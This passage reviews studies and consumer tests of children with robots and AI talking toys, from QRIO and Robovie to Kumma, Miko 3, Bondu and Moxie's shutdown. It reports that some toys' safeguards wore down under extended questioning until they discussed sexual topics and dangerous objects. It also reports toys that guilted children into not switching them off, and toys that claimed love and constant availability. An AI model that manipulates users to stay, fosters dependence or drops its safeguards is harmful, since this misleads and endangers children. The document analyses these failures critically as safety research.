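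A correlation close to 1 is less impressive here than it sounds. The toddlers directed 52.9% of their deliberate touches at each other's arms and hands, 17.6% at the face, 11.8% each at the trunk and legs, and 5.9% at the head. These percentages fit a total of 17 touches, or a multiple of 17, so the standard of comparison may rest on very few observations. The large share for arms and hands also makes a high correlation easy to reach. If children touched a robot's arms and hands most often and its other four parts equally, the correlation would be about 0.98 whether the arms and hands received 30% of the touches or 90%. The rise therefore mainly shows that the toddlers increasingly reached for QRIO's arms and hands. They may have done this in play, but they also pulled the robot's hand to help it up after a fall.

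The researchers got better evidence by comparing QRIO with two other toys they left in the room, a teddy bear and an inanimate robot called Robby, which looked like QRIO. Children often handled Robby in ways that would count as violent towards a person, but never QRIO. By the end they hugged QRIO more than Robby, although QRIO was harder to hold, and they never hugged the bear. When QRIO lay down because its battery was low, they put a blanket over it and said "night-night". Some of this gentleness came from the teachers. The researchers had advised them to tell the children not to worry when QRIO fell, but the teachers taught the children to be careful with it because they didn't want them to learn that it was acceptable to push each other over.

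Tanaka and colleagues concluded that "long-term bonding and socialization occurred", but they did not test for bonding separately, a gap that Khan and Blagrove also noted. By "bonding", they meant that the children stayed interested in the robot, touched it much as they touched each other, and hugged and cared for it. The study also had no comparison classroom without a robot, and a child who was 14 months old in March would touch and play with others differently by July anyway. But growing up does not easily explain why the children's interest fell when QRIO became repetitive and then recovered, so the robot's behaviour mattered to them while they were with it.

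### Robovie and the closet

After the study with the stuffed dog, some of the same researchers compared AIBO with a living dog. Children were no more likely to say it was okay to hit the robot than the real dog, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. But Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) acknowledged in *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now* that moral questions about AIBO were hard to interpret. A child may object to throwing AIBO in the bin only because it is expensive. For the new study, the researchers wrote more specific questions and asked some of them about a person and a broom as well as a robot. WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie* traces the idea to a film with a closet scene, which members of the laboratory watched together, and dates the sessions to 2007.

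Ninety children took part, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15. Each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a wheeled humanoid with two arms. It greeted the child by name, talked about the coral in an aquarium, asked for help moving a ball out of its way, and complimented the child's shoes but got their colour wrong. After a round of the guessing game "I Spy", it asked for a hug, and 94% of the children gave it one. During the next round, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie it had to go into the closet. Robovie said this was unfair because it had not had enough chances to guess. It also said that being called just a robot hurt its feelings. At the closet door it added, "I'm scared of being in the closet."

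Two technicians in another room controlled the robot, Robovie, as Live Science reported in *Robots Could Be Future Playmates for Kids*, but the children did not know this. When an interviewer later mentioned another child who thought somebody at a computer was controlling Robovie, 81% disagreed. The interview lasted 50 minutes, and the main answers varied with age.

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
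|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| It was not all right to stop Robovie's turn in the game | 70% | 93% | 57% |
| Robovie could be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| I might go to Robovie for comfort if I were sad | 53% | 60% | 52% |

Each age group had 30 children, so the 13-point difference between 9- and 12-year-olds on the closet question amounts to only four children. When the researchers combined the answers into scales, they found no significant difference between these two ages. The 15-year-olds scored lower on the moral scale than both younger groups. Kahn and colleagues did not test adults, so they could not say whether belief in Robovie keeps declining after 15 or whether teenagers are unusually sceptical.

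Across all ages, 54% of the children thought it was wrong to put Robovie in the closet, while 98% said it would be wrong to put a person there and nobody objected to a broom. The researchers also applied a stricter test, in which a child had to give a moral reason, such as fairness, and say that the act would be wrong even in a country where people did it routinely. Only 31% met this test for Robovie, compared with 74% for a person. Just 14% said that nobody could own Robovie and 11% that nobody could sell it, so many children apparently thought it was wrong to interrupt Robovie's game but acceptable to sell the robot.

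Kahn and colleagues cite evidence against the suspicion that children in such studies are only pretending. In an unpublished dissertation, Severson, a co-author of the Robovie study, asked children aged 7 and 10 whether they had to pretend that Pleo, a robot dinosaur, could feel their touch. The answers showed pretence about a stuffed dog, but not among the children who attributed feelings and moral standing to Pleo. A more serious weakness of the Robovie study is that the robot pleaded with every child. Without a version in which it went quietly into the closet, the researchers could not tell how much of the children's concern came from the friendly 15 minutes beforehand and how much from what the robot said at the end. Hardly any child spoke up as the robot was being put away, and many formed, or at least voiced, a judgement only when an adult asked for one.

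A protest like this could make it harder for a family to switch a robot off. Unlike M3GAN, a simple machine could not override a shutdown, but a child might take its side if it says it is scared. Kahn and colleagues saw a dilemma in how a robot should respond to orders. They worried that a robot that obeys a child's every order might teach her to treat companions as servants, but a robot designed to push back by claiming hurt feelings would be making false claims about itself. A robot could avoid part of this problem by refusing unreasonable orders without claiming to suffer.

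### Gabbo in London children's centres

Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson, who study child development at Cambridge, published *AI in the Early Years* on 13 March 2026, as the university research centre CHIA announced in *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026). Spichak reports in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* that Goodacre and Gibson found only seven relevant earlier studies, all from between 2019 and 2022, and that only one of the toys in them was on sale, a penguin-shaped robot called Luka that helps children read.

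According to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, the researchers surveyed early-years educators, then held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. With the charity Babyzone, they filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo for the first time. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the children talk. *A super-duper awesome pet*, a preprint that appears to describe the same sessions, gives the children's ages as three to five. The project focused on areas with high levels of disadvantage, and the researchers kept the group small to study the play in detail.

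The children hugged and kissed Gabbo and told it that they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. They were also curious about what it could perceive. Goodacre cautioned that this might simply reflect vivid imaginations, but she also saw potential for an unhealthy relationship. One practitioner worried about children bonding with a toy that "they think loves them back, but doesn't".

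Gabbo responded badly to some strong feelings. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it replied with a "friendly reminder" to keep to the guidelines provided, and asked how the child would like to proceed. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, said it was "a happy little bot" and suggested they keep the fun going. The researchers noted that this may have signalled to the child that the sadness was unimportant.

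These two replies probably had different causes. Gabbo misheard the sad child, so better speech recognition might have helped. Its reply to "I love you" reads like a safety rule applied to the wrong sentence. But a toy that said "I love you too" would create the one-sided relationship that the practitioner feared. A better reply might thank the child kindly and bring her mother into the conversation. The toy should do the same when a child says she is sad. Goodacre worried that a child who tells the toy about her feelings instead of a grown-up may get no comfort from either.

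Pretend play went wrong even when Gabbo heard correctly. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said that it could not open it and changed the subject. When another child told Gabbo it was time to sleep, it said that it did not sleep. The toddlers in San Diego had more success playing this sleep game with QRIO, because QRIO lay down when its battery was low and could not contradict them. When Gabbo rejects the role a child gives it, the child has to give up the game or argue for it.

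Gabbo also worked less well when more than one person was playing, although the researchers advise parents to play with it alongside their children. It sometimes failed to respond when children interrupted it, or responded to a parent's voice as if it were the child's. Several children became visibly frustrated when it did not seem to be listening.

Older children may respond to such failures differently. For *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues gave Gabbo and two other Curio toys to eight children aged 6 to 11 in October 2025. When conversations broke down, these children tested and provoked the toys instead of losing interest, and their play became increasingly hostile. They belonged to a group that regularly helps the University of Washington design technology, so they were probably more confident than most children about looking for a machine's limits.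 A three-year-old is less likely to recognise that a bad answer is the toy's fault.

### Language benefits and recommendations

Most of the parents and educators in the Cambridge study thought AI toys could help children learn to communicate. One parent said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." In *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, a preprint on the views of people working in early-years education, participants had a similar hope about language but did not think toys should take on social roles such as friendship.

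These were opinions about what the toys might do. The researchers did not measure the children's vocabulary or speech before and after they played with Gabbo, and one short session would have been too little to change either. CHIA overstated the evidence when it announced that the researchers had found that such toys could support language development. Some benefit is still plausible. Dana Suskind told Spichak that children who are anxious about reading find it easier to read to a social robot, but that they still need to be able to read in front of people.

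Goodacre and Gibson's recommendations went well beyond what they saw in the play sessions, and drew on the survey and focus groups too. Nearly half of the practitioners surveyed did not know where to find reliable information about AI safety for young children, and 69% said the sector needed more guidance. Some feared that any benefits would reach only families who could afford the toys. The Childhood Trust's *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide*, from the charity that commissioned the work, sets out what the report asks of each group:

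- Families should look into a toy's features and consider its purpose, benefits and risks before buying it. The university's account adds that they should keep it in a shared room and talk with the child about what it says.
- Early-years practitioners should use their networks to draw attention to the toys.
- Toy makers should design for children's physical and psychological safety. The researchers also want them to test toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists before release.
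- Companies that supply language models should give access only to toy makers that demonstrate ethical design principles.
- Regulators should limit toys' ability to affirm friendship with young children.

The researchers also want clearer privacy policies and safety labels. Goodacre suggested to Spichak that labels should describe a toy's language model, training data and safeguards, much as food labels list nutrients. Such labels would help specialists compare products, but few parents could use them to predict how a toy would answer a sad three-year-old. Testing the toy with children before sale would reveal more, and the observations of Gabbo support that recommendation most directly. Consumer groups have also tested Gabbo and other talking toys, mostly with adults posing as children.

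The software in these toys can change after a study ends. According to *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys*, the Gabbo sessions took place in spring 2025, almost a year before the report appeared. A newer version might accept an imaginary present, but the researchers' broader concern would remain, because a toy that played better might also make children more willing to confide in it.

### Why a first meeting cannot show lasting effects

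Across the four studies, children from toddlers to teenagers quickly began to treat a robot as something that could respond to them. Toddlers put QRIO to bed even though it barely communicated, and children hugged Gabbo even though it misunderstood them. As with Harlow's monkeys, the children's fondness did not show that they were receiving good care.

None of the studies can show whether children are better or worse off a year later. Children spent at most 45 minutes with AIBO and 15 with Robovie, and researchers filmed children meeting Gabbo for the first time. Enthusiasm at a first meeting may fade within a week or develop into the dependence that parents fear. QRIO stayed for five months, but Tanaka and colleagues measured how the toddlers treated the robot, not how their speech, friendships or ties to their parents developed.

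To find out whether a toy helps or harms children, researchers need to compare children who have it with similar children who don't. Comparing buyers with other families would be misleading, because parents who buy a talking toy may already talk to their children more, or less, than other parents. Researchers could instead give the toy to a randomly chosen half of a group of willing families, and to the rest a year later. Before the second half received it, they could compare the two groups of children on vocabulary and how much they talked with their parents.

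Such a study would have to be large. The toy might raise vocabulary scores by a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. By the usual formula, researchers would need about 250 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A small study could also miss rare harms. If one child in 20 became dependent on the toy, a study of 14 children would have a roughly even chance of including no such child, even if it lasted long enough for dependence to develop.

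Researchers would also need to observe the toy at home. Writers for the American think tank Brookings describe children aged five and six who named an AI toy Gremmy, tucked it into a doll's bed and returned to it throughout the day. When its battery ran low, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger but didn't suggest that he ask an adult, and he began searching the house. This was only one family, but the incident would not have happened in a short session with a toy that a researcher had already charged.

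## Tests of talking AI toys in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have filmed very few children with toys that run on language models. Most of the evidence about how these toys behave comes from adults who bought and talked to them, sometimes for more than half an hour. Two American nonprofits and a television network carried out the best-known tests.

### How a talking toy works

The toy does little of the work itself. The Kumma teddy bear, which the company FoloToy sells for $99, has a battery, a microphone, a speaker and an internet hotspot, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. Computers elsewhere produce the conversation, typically in five steps:

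1. The toy records the child and sends the recording over the internet, where speech-recognition software turns it into text.
2. The maker's software adds written instructions, for example that the model is playing a cheerful bear, is talking to a five-year-old and must avoid certain subjects. It also adds the conversation so far and anything it has stored about the child.
3. A language model composes a reply to all of this text.
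4. A filter may check the reply and replace it if it touches on a forbidden subject.
5. Speech software turns the reply into a synthetic voice, which the toy plays.

The model itself stores nothing from one day to the next. If the bear mentions a child's rabbit by name, the maker's software has saved the name and added it to the model's input.

Toy makers usually pay to use a language model that an AI company developed for adults, and the AI company may know little about them. *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* (da Costa) describes a March 2026 investigation by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, which found more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's technology. PIRG's researchers also set up teddy-bear chatbots in 15 minutes, and found that the large AI companies required only an email address and a credit card from developers.

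### Who tested the toys

PIRG publishes a toy-safety report called "Trouble in Toyland" before Christmas each year. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) tested four toys with chatbots: Kumma, Curio's Grok rocket, the Miko 3 robot and Robot MINI. PIRG tested seven toys for the 2026 edition, which Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes in detail.

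For its January 2026 assessment, Common Sense Media tested Miko 3, Curio's Grem and a toy called Bondu. Its researchers set up accounts for imaginary children aged 6 to 13, asked the toys prepared questions and also played with them freely. They read the privacy policies and tried the parental controls.

In 2026, NBC News reporters tested the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat for children aged three and up. They chose it because it was near the top of Amazon's results for "AI toys", according to World Journal's *AI玩具貓很會「講故事」 為何沃爾瑪、Target急下架* ("The AI toy cat is good at telling stories: why Walmart and Target rushed to remove it").

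### Unsuitable subjects, and safeguards that wear off

In 2025 PIRG's testers got the Kumma bear to explain how to light a match and to discuss sexual subjects in depth. The National (2025) reports that these conversations lasted more than ten minutes. The bear also brought up sexual ideas that the testers had not mentioned. In 2026 the GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy, and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny gave sexually explicit answers. Their makers market them for children as young as three.

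KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that the Panda and the Bunny at first treated the tester as a child but stopped doing so as the conversation went on. The Bunny's safeguards started to weaken after about 20 minutes, and the Panda's after 30 to 40. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote both PIRG reports, told KERO that getting past the safeguards took extended questioning.

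The safeguards probably weaken because the model composes each reply from all the text in front of it, and the maker's instructions become a smaller share of that text as the conversation grows. Suppose the instructions run to 300 words, and child and toy together speak 100 words a minute. The instructions make up three quarters of the text after one minute, but only about 9% after half an hour. The rest is conversation, which may have drifted a long way from anything suitable for a child. PIRG's tests show the weakening, but this explanation is an inference. One detail from KERO supports it. Switching the Panda off and on again did not restore its safeguards, and the old conversation had probably survived the restart, since the Panda, unlike the other toys, could pick up a conversation a month later.

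All seven toys in the 2026 test gave some information about where to find dangerous household objects, such as knives or bleach, according to CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*. Even the Ebloma ILY Yeti did, although ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* reports that its safeguards against mature content generally worked. It makes sense for a model developed for adults to answer such questions, because an adult who asks where people keep plastic bags probably needs one. The same answer is dangerous for a three-year-old, but it contains no word that an ordinary filter would catch.

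Pixie-Paw's safeguards covered some subjects and missed others. When NBC's reporters asked about genocides and war crimes, the toy cat described them explicitly, including the sexual violence. It would not explain how to use a nerve agent but described how the agent kills. It did not answer questions about antisemitism or how to use a gun. Contixo advertises the cat as using ChatGPT technology, although OpenAI's terms require ChatGPT users to be at least 13. OpenAI told NBC that it was investigating whether Contixo was using its models.

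Common Sense Media rated 27% of the replies in its assessment as unsuitable for children, a category that included risky advice and replies too mature for the child's stated age. Miko 3 gave a tester posing as an eight-year-old several suggestions for dangerous places to jump from, with only a reminder to be safe. Bondu responded appropriately to another supposed eight-year-old's statements about self-harm and flagged them for the parents. In the next exchange, it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals and flagged nothing.

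Bondu's lapse points to a design problem. A question about cleaning products looks harmless to a filter that ignores what the child said a minute earlier, but a safeguard that considers the whole conversation may be more likely to weaken over half an hour. A toy probably needs to check each message both on its own and in context, and perhaps should also stop and alert an adult after any mention of self-harm.

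The toys' dependence on models developed for adults is well documented, but it only partly explains the failures, because some makers have restrained such models much better than others.

### Kumma's suspension and return

FoloToy's Kumma is the clearest example of a maker improving a toy after a bad test. PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. A day later OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules, according to aggregoctt's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, a repost of a December 2025 article. FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that the company would carry out "an internal safety audit". It stopped selling its other AI toys as well.

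Kumma was back on sale within a month. PIRG tested it again in December and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual practices. In the 2026 test, it ended unsuitable conversations, even long ones. The terms of OpenAI's suspension remain private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement came from a different model, better instructions or a stricter filter.

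PIRG also found in 2025 that the Alilo Bunny gave sexually explicit answers. An Alilo spokesperson told NBC that December that the company was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review and verification process", but the toy gave such answers again a year later. Parents could not have known in December 2025 which of the two companies' promises to believe.

Kumma's return also shows the limits of content tests, since a bear that never mentions sex or matches may still be hard for a child to stop using. In excerpts from *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys* on SoylentNews, Cross describes unsuitable talk as a fixable fault, but she is also concerned about toys that work well enough to become a child's best friend.

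### When the child wants to stop

Two of the four toys PIRG tested in 2025 sometimes discouraged testers from leaving. According to SoylentNews, they were Miko 3 and Curio's Grok. Cross recalled that when she tried to turn Miko off, it sometimes seemed upset and suggested another activity. "You shouldn't have a toy guilting a child into not turning it off," she said. Gabbo, another Curio toy, did not discourage the children in the Cambridge study from leaving.

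Common Sense Media found that Bondu sent several follow-up messages when a tester posing as a six-year-old ignored it. Miko 3 started a nursery rhyme that nobody had asked for. When the tester pressed the stop button, it suggested checking with a grown-up and resumed the song, and it did the same when the tester pressed the button again.

These replies cross a boundary that the child has set, but probably for different reasons. The problem with the stop button looks like a fault, and Common Sense Media lists it among the technical failures. Messages to a child who has gone quiet must come from a software feature, which a designer might have added for children who are shy or slow to answer. The sad replies are the hardest to explain. Language models learn from human writing, in which friends often regret parting, so a model told to play an affectionate friend may object to a goodbye even if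 nobody planned it.

Critics suspect a commercial motive. Common Sense Media points out that some toys offer 30 free hours a month, about an hour a day, and then charge for more, so a child's fondness for the toy can bring in money. A maker that sells the toy once has less of a motive, because it usually has to pay the AI company for every extra minute of conversation. The tests do not show that companies designed these replies for profit. Internal documents, or trials in which a company compared different goodbyes, would be much better evidence of intent.

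*AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids*, a November 2025 advisory from the children's advocacy group Fairplay, cites a Harvard Business School study which found that popular chatbots often manipulate users into continuing the conversation. The study examined how companion apps respond when adults say goodbye. An adult may recognise a guilt-inducing reply as a trick and close the app, but a four-year-old may think she has hurt her friend's feelings. Such replies could therefore keep a young child talking more easily than an adult, although young children are also more likely to lose interest and wander off. Nobody has measured whether these replies keep young children playing for longer.

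A toy's sad reply, like Robovie's plea at the closet door, pressures the child but leaves the off switch working. A corrigible toy would also have to avoid influencing the child's decision to turn it off.

This fault also appears fixable. Cross told KERO in 2026 that Miko was no longer clingy when a user left, and that parents could now turn off its chatbot and keep its games and stories. In Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids*, Danny Katz of PIRG's Colorado branch still described toys that try to keep a child playing, but did not name them.

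### Love, trust and bedtime

When a Common Sense Media tester told Miko 3 that she loved it and looked forward to their chats, it replied that the chats made it happy too. When told of a crush, the robot described itself blushing and said it wished it could hold hands. When a tester worried about using Bondu too much, the toy answered, "I'm real as your friend", and stressed that it was always available. Grem also promised a tester that it would always be available, right after she said she could trust it with her thoughts.

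When a child makes a remark that should prompt some distance, the toys encourage more closeness. If a child worried about spending too much time with a babysitter, a sensible babysitter might suggest a friend to play with.

Common Sense Media attributes these replies to deliberate design. Fairplay found that Gabbo introduces itself to children as a "friendly, trustworthy buddy", which lends this some support. The individual replies could also come from chatbots' general tendency to go along with whatever a user says. Either way, the maker could instruct the model to respond differently and test whether it did.

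Agreeableness also explains the clearest conflict with bedtime. A tester asked Miko 3 whether they could talk all night. It said "Of course" and asked about her favourite animal. The robot behaved as if the hour did not matter, though it did not help her hide from her parents or break a rule they had given it. Some AI toys let parents set time limits. These limits are safer when ordinary software enforces them than when the language model has to remember them, because a child cannot persuade a timer to keep the toy on. In a survey by Common Sense Media, 79% of parents worried that it would be difficult to limit a child's use of AI toy companions.

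Parents who supervise by reading transcripts may see only part of the conversation. Common Sense Media found that words were missing from transcripts without explanation and that alerts about risky conversations arrived late. No toy warned parents that a child might be becoming dependent on it. A toy that promised secrecy would make supervision harder, but a child can also keep a conversation from her parents by having it in her bedroom.

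### Listening, photographing and storing

Cross told KERO that a company, and typically several, receives whatever a child tells a talking toy and may store it.

Toys differ in when they listen. Murray and colleagues found that one toy recorded only while the user held down a button. Another started recording when it heard a particular word and continued for ten seconds after the speaker stopped. A third listened all the time, which the testers discovered when it joined in a conversation nearby. In 2026 PIRG found that Curio's Grok and the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, listened whenever they were on. A toy that always listens is easier for a small child to use, but it also records parents and visiting friends, who may not know that it is recording.

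The Ropet also photographed a researcher unexpectedly, even in its Minor Mode, which the company claims prevents new photographs. This is worse than having no such control, because parents who had switched the mode on would have stopped worrying about the camera. PIRG's test showed that the toy took the photographs, but not whether the cause was a software error or a misleading description of the mode.

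Families often cannot find out what happens to the recordings. Santa Clara University's *Bunnies that switch voices* reports that PIRG could not find any terms from Kumma's maker explaining what data its toys collected. In March 2026 US senators raised PIRG's findings in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They wrote that some toys had misrepresented their data practices to users and some had failed to obtain the consent required by the federal children's privacy law.

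Bondu's case shows that even a well-meaning company can expose children's data. In January 2026, Wired reported a security flaw that left records of more than 50,000 conversations between children and their Bondu toys open to outsiders. According to Kurir's *Roditelji kupili detetu plišanu mačku* ("Parents bought their child a plush cat"), the records contained transcripts, names, dates of birth and details of the children's habits. The company fixed the flaw after it was warned. Kurir does not report that anyone misused the data, but the stored details that help the toy talk to a child like an old friend would also help a stranger gain the child's trust.

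Stored conversations can also cause trouble within a family. Cross warned that if an adult or older sibling had worn down the Panda's safeguards, a younger child might later pick up the toy with that conversation still in its memory. Deleting old conversations would solve this problem and reduce the security risk, but the toy would no longer remember details such as the rabbit's name.

### What the tests say about ordinary play

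The tests show that particular toys can give particular replies. A single recording is enough to show this, and FoloToy's response suggests that it did not doubt what PIRG had heard. None of the tests measured how often children hear such replies, which parents would also need to know to judge how worried to be.

The testers were looking for failures. A three-year-old is unlikely to question a toy cat about chemical weapons, as NBC's reporters did, and few would spend half an hour steering a conversation with a toy panda towards sex. Such testing is normal in product safety. Engineers testing a cot, for example, apply more force than most babies can. These tests show how a product can fail, but not how often it fails at home.

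Common Sense Media compares a share of families with a share of replies when it concludes that AI toys say inappropriate things much more often than parents report. In its survey, 4% of parents whose children used AI toys said that the toy had said something inappropriate. In its tests, 27% of the toys' replies were unsuitable, but many of the questions were chosen to cause trouble. The 4% is also weak evidence, because it represents only about six parents if the families who used the toys were roughly the 15% of 1,004 who had bought one. A third of the parents whose children used AI toys were unsure whether the toy had said anything inappropriate, so some incidents have probably gone unnoticed.

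The tests also used small samples. According to the 2026 coalition letter described below, Amazon's American site listed more than 50 AI toys, and SoylentNews reports that over 1,500 AI toy companies were registered in China by October 2025. NBC sensibly chose a toy that shoppers would easily find, but its results cannot represent the whole market.

PIRG and Fairplay campaign against these toys, and Common Sense Media advises parents not to buy them for children aged five and under. Advocates have reason to publicise the worst replies, but they also reported results that weakened their case, such as the improvements in Kumma and Miko 3. Common Sense Media noted that the toys handled simple requests and usually rejected obvious stereotypes. Fairplay's advisory is less careful, calling the toys' educational benefits "minimal" while complaining that independent researchers have not yet assessed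 them. Without that research, nobody can know how large the benefits are.

Conversations that children have already had would give a better estimate. With parents' permission, independent researchers could take a random sample of a toy's stored transcripts, remove the names and have child-development specialists rate the replies. If they found no seriously unsuitable reply in 1,000 conversations, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3 in 1,000. At 3 in 1,000, a child who talked to the toy once a day would still hear such a reply about once a year. The transcripts would also show how often the toy objected when a child said goodbye, and whether the child then stayed.

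### The industry's answer, and the shops'

In their 2025 edition, Murray and colleagues report the Toy Association's answer that every toy sold in the United States must meet strict safety standards, wherever it was made and however it is sold. The association represents about 850 American toy manufacturers. Its answer is reassuring about hazards with clear regulatory limits, such as lead in paint or small parts that could choke a child, but it doesn't address how a toy responds when a child says goodbye. Katz told Denver7 that very few rules cover safety testing for what AI toys do.

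Campaigners therefore began to press online marketplaces. More than 150 organisations and experts had endorsed Fairplay's 2025 advisory, according to Michigan Public (2025), but it only asked families not to buy the toys. On 23 November 2026 a coalition of similar size asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed that they were safe. Its letter described listings that promoted toys for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. Amazon replied that it required sellers to obey the law, and eBay said that it continually reviewed its policies.

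Walmart, Target and Macy's had already removed Pixie-Paw after NBC contacted them, and Kurir reports that Amazon did too. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's also took down listings for toys that PIRG had flagged in 2026. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reports that in early December Amazon was removing many AI toys and introducing a kind of screening that it might usually reserve for products such as fire extinguishers and life jackets.

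Screening could catch a toy like Pixie-Paw if examiners talked to it long enough, but ten minutes would not have been enough for the Panda or the Bunny. Consumer advocates did not want to leave the decision to companies, and Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand for* (2026) reports that they were urging states to ban the toys, as lawmakers in California and New York had already proposed.

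## The shutdown of Moxie, a companion robot for children

In December 2024 the American company Embodied told customers that their Moxie robots would stop working, probably within days. Talking toys such as Kumma worried people because of what they said, whereas Moxie upset children because it stopped talking, and the loss was greatest for the children who liked it best.

### What Embodied promised parents

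Maja Matarić, one of the roboticists who disagreed with the Sharkeys in 2010, founded Embodied in 2016 with Paolo Pirjanian, a former chief technology officer of the robot maker iRobot. Ackerman, in *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*, reports that at launch Moxie was meant to help children aged about six to nine practise taking turns, making eye contact and managing their feelings. Pirjanian said that parents of autistic children clearly needed such help and wanted to use the same robot with their other children.

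Each week had a theme, such as kindness, and the child helped Moxie with "missions" that included drawing, breathing exercises and finding ways to be kind to others. Embodied expected children to use the robot for 15 to 20 minutes a day at first, and later three to five times a week. If a child tried to do too much at once, Moxie acted tired and went to sleep. The robot cost $1,500 with a year's content, and $60 a month after that. By the end of 2024 the price had fallen to $799.

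Embodied also worked hard to make children like the robot. Moxie's eye contact, body language and facial expressions were "designed to foster a sense of connection", according to Scallon (2022) in *3 Tips on how to think about robotics for your business*, a post for an Amazon fund that had invested in the company. Moxie had large green eyes, a teardrop-shaped head and the voice of a boy of about eight. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) write in *I don't Want You to Die* that the voice made it easy for children to see Moxie as a friend rather than an authority figure. The Mozilla Foundation's privacy review, *Moxie Robot*, notes that Embodied claimed the robot had endless compassion and unlimited patience.

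Pirjanian told Ackerman that the robot used a reward loop borrowed from video games. "We do not want to make addictive games," he said, but similar psychology would get children through milestones that were good for them. When a child said "I don't want to talk about it", Moxie gently insisted, then moved on, but returned to important topics later. But Moxie also fell asleep after too much play, which suggests that the company did not only want children to play longer.

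### Why the robot needed the company's servers

Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told owners that Moxie's core features relied on the cloud (computers elsewhere that a company owns or rents) and that none of its interactive or learning functions would work without it. Early descriptions had suggested that the robot was largely self-sufficient. Ackerman reported that 90% of the processing took place on the robot and that camera images stayed there, and The Robot Report wrote that Moxie could run the latest machine-learning algorithms "without ever needing the cloud".

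These statements can all be true, because a robot may do nine tenths of its computing itself and still be useless without messages from a server. Moxie had also changed since its launch. Axios' *Moxie is an AI robot offering kids a supportive companion* (May 2024) presented it as one of a new generation of robots that ran on large language models. The Mozilla Foundation found that Embodied shared what children said with companies including Google and OpenAI. Parents who had read only the early descriptions could easily have believed that the robot would keep working if Embodied closed.

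### The closing notice and the farewells

Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported the closure on 10 December. Embodied said that an investor ready to lead a crucial funding round had withdrawn at the last minute. It offered no refunds, but said that if someone bought the company or its assets, it would try to give priority to customers who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days, some of them as a holiday gift. Families paying in instalments had to contact their lender. Repairs, customer support and the parents' app would also end.

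Embodied added that its terms of service let it stop at any time without warning, and that it was giving notice "as a courtesy". It included a letter to help parents explain the closure to children in an age-appropriate way.

Some owners filmed their goodbyes. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* describes a video in which a woman named Heather tells her Moxie that she loves it. The robot says it loves her too, thanks her for their chats and asks whether she would like to share a special memory "before we say goodbye". Aftermath describes TikTok videos of children, and Yang and colleagues write that children sobbed and pleaded for someone to save their friend.

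The videos show that some children were very upset, but not how many. Embodied claimed to have reached tens of thousands of American families. When Yang and colleagues searched TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in August 2025, only 11 of the 280 results were separate videos about the shutdown. Parents have little reason to film a child who isn't upset. Khan and Blagrove want researchers to use unplanned interruptions like this one to test whether a child's bond with a robot is an attachment, but the videos recorded only the first reactions.

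### The attempt to keep Moxie running

Ten days after the Axios report, Embodied announced a possible way to keep the robots working. OSnews' *The Moxie child support robot gets new lease on life* quotes the company as saying that, after appeals from customers, some of its former engineers were writing OpenMoxie, a program that would run on a family's own computer and replace the company's servers. AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort* warned that owners first had to install an urgent update over the internet.

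Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, the letter that accompanied the finished program, announced that the servers would close by 30 January 2025. After that, a Moxie would work only if its owner had installed both the update and OpenMoxie. The company could not help anyone who got stuck, and referred them to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video. It did not guarantee that the result would work or be secure.

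The program restored much of what Moxie could do. DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project's online guide, lists daily missions, reading and a workout among the supported activities, but excludes some newer ones, such as Ocean Explorer. A few weeks earlier, Embodied had told families that nobody could replicate the cloud services locally.

Yang and colleagues call OpenMoxie "damage control" and say that it demanded significant programming skills. They may overstate the difficulty, since its guide begins with instructions for people who only want to install and run it. But a parent still had to set up a server at home before a deadline, with no one to phone for help. Some families managed this and kept their robot, while others with equally upset children lost theirs.

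### Whom onlookers held responsible

Yang and colleagues took four of the 11 videos, all showing children in distress, and edited them into a four-minute film. In an online survey, 72 American adults watched it, chose from a list who they thought was responsible, and explained their choices in their own words. They then said whether a company should have to keep such a service running. Half of the 70 who gave details about themselves were parents.

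The participants named the robot company most often, but most of their explanations spread the responsibility more widely. The framework that Yang and colleagues built from the answers assigns duties to five parties:

- The company should manage its money soundly, plan for the end of the service and tell parents that children may become deeply attached.
- Developers should make the robot's basic functions independent of the company's servers.
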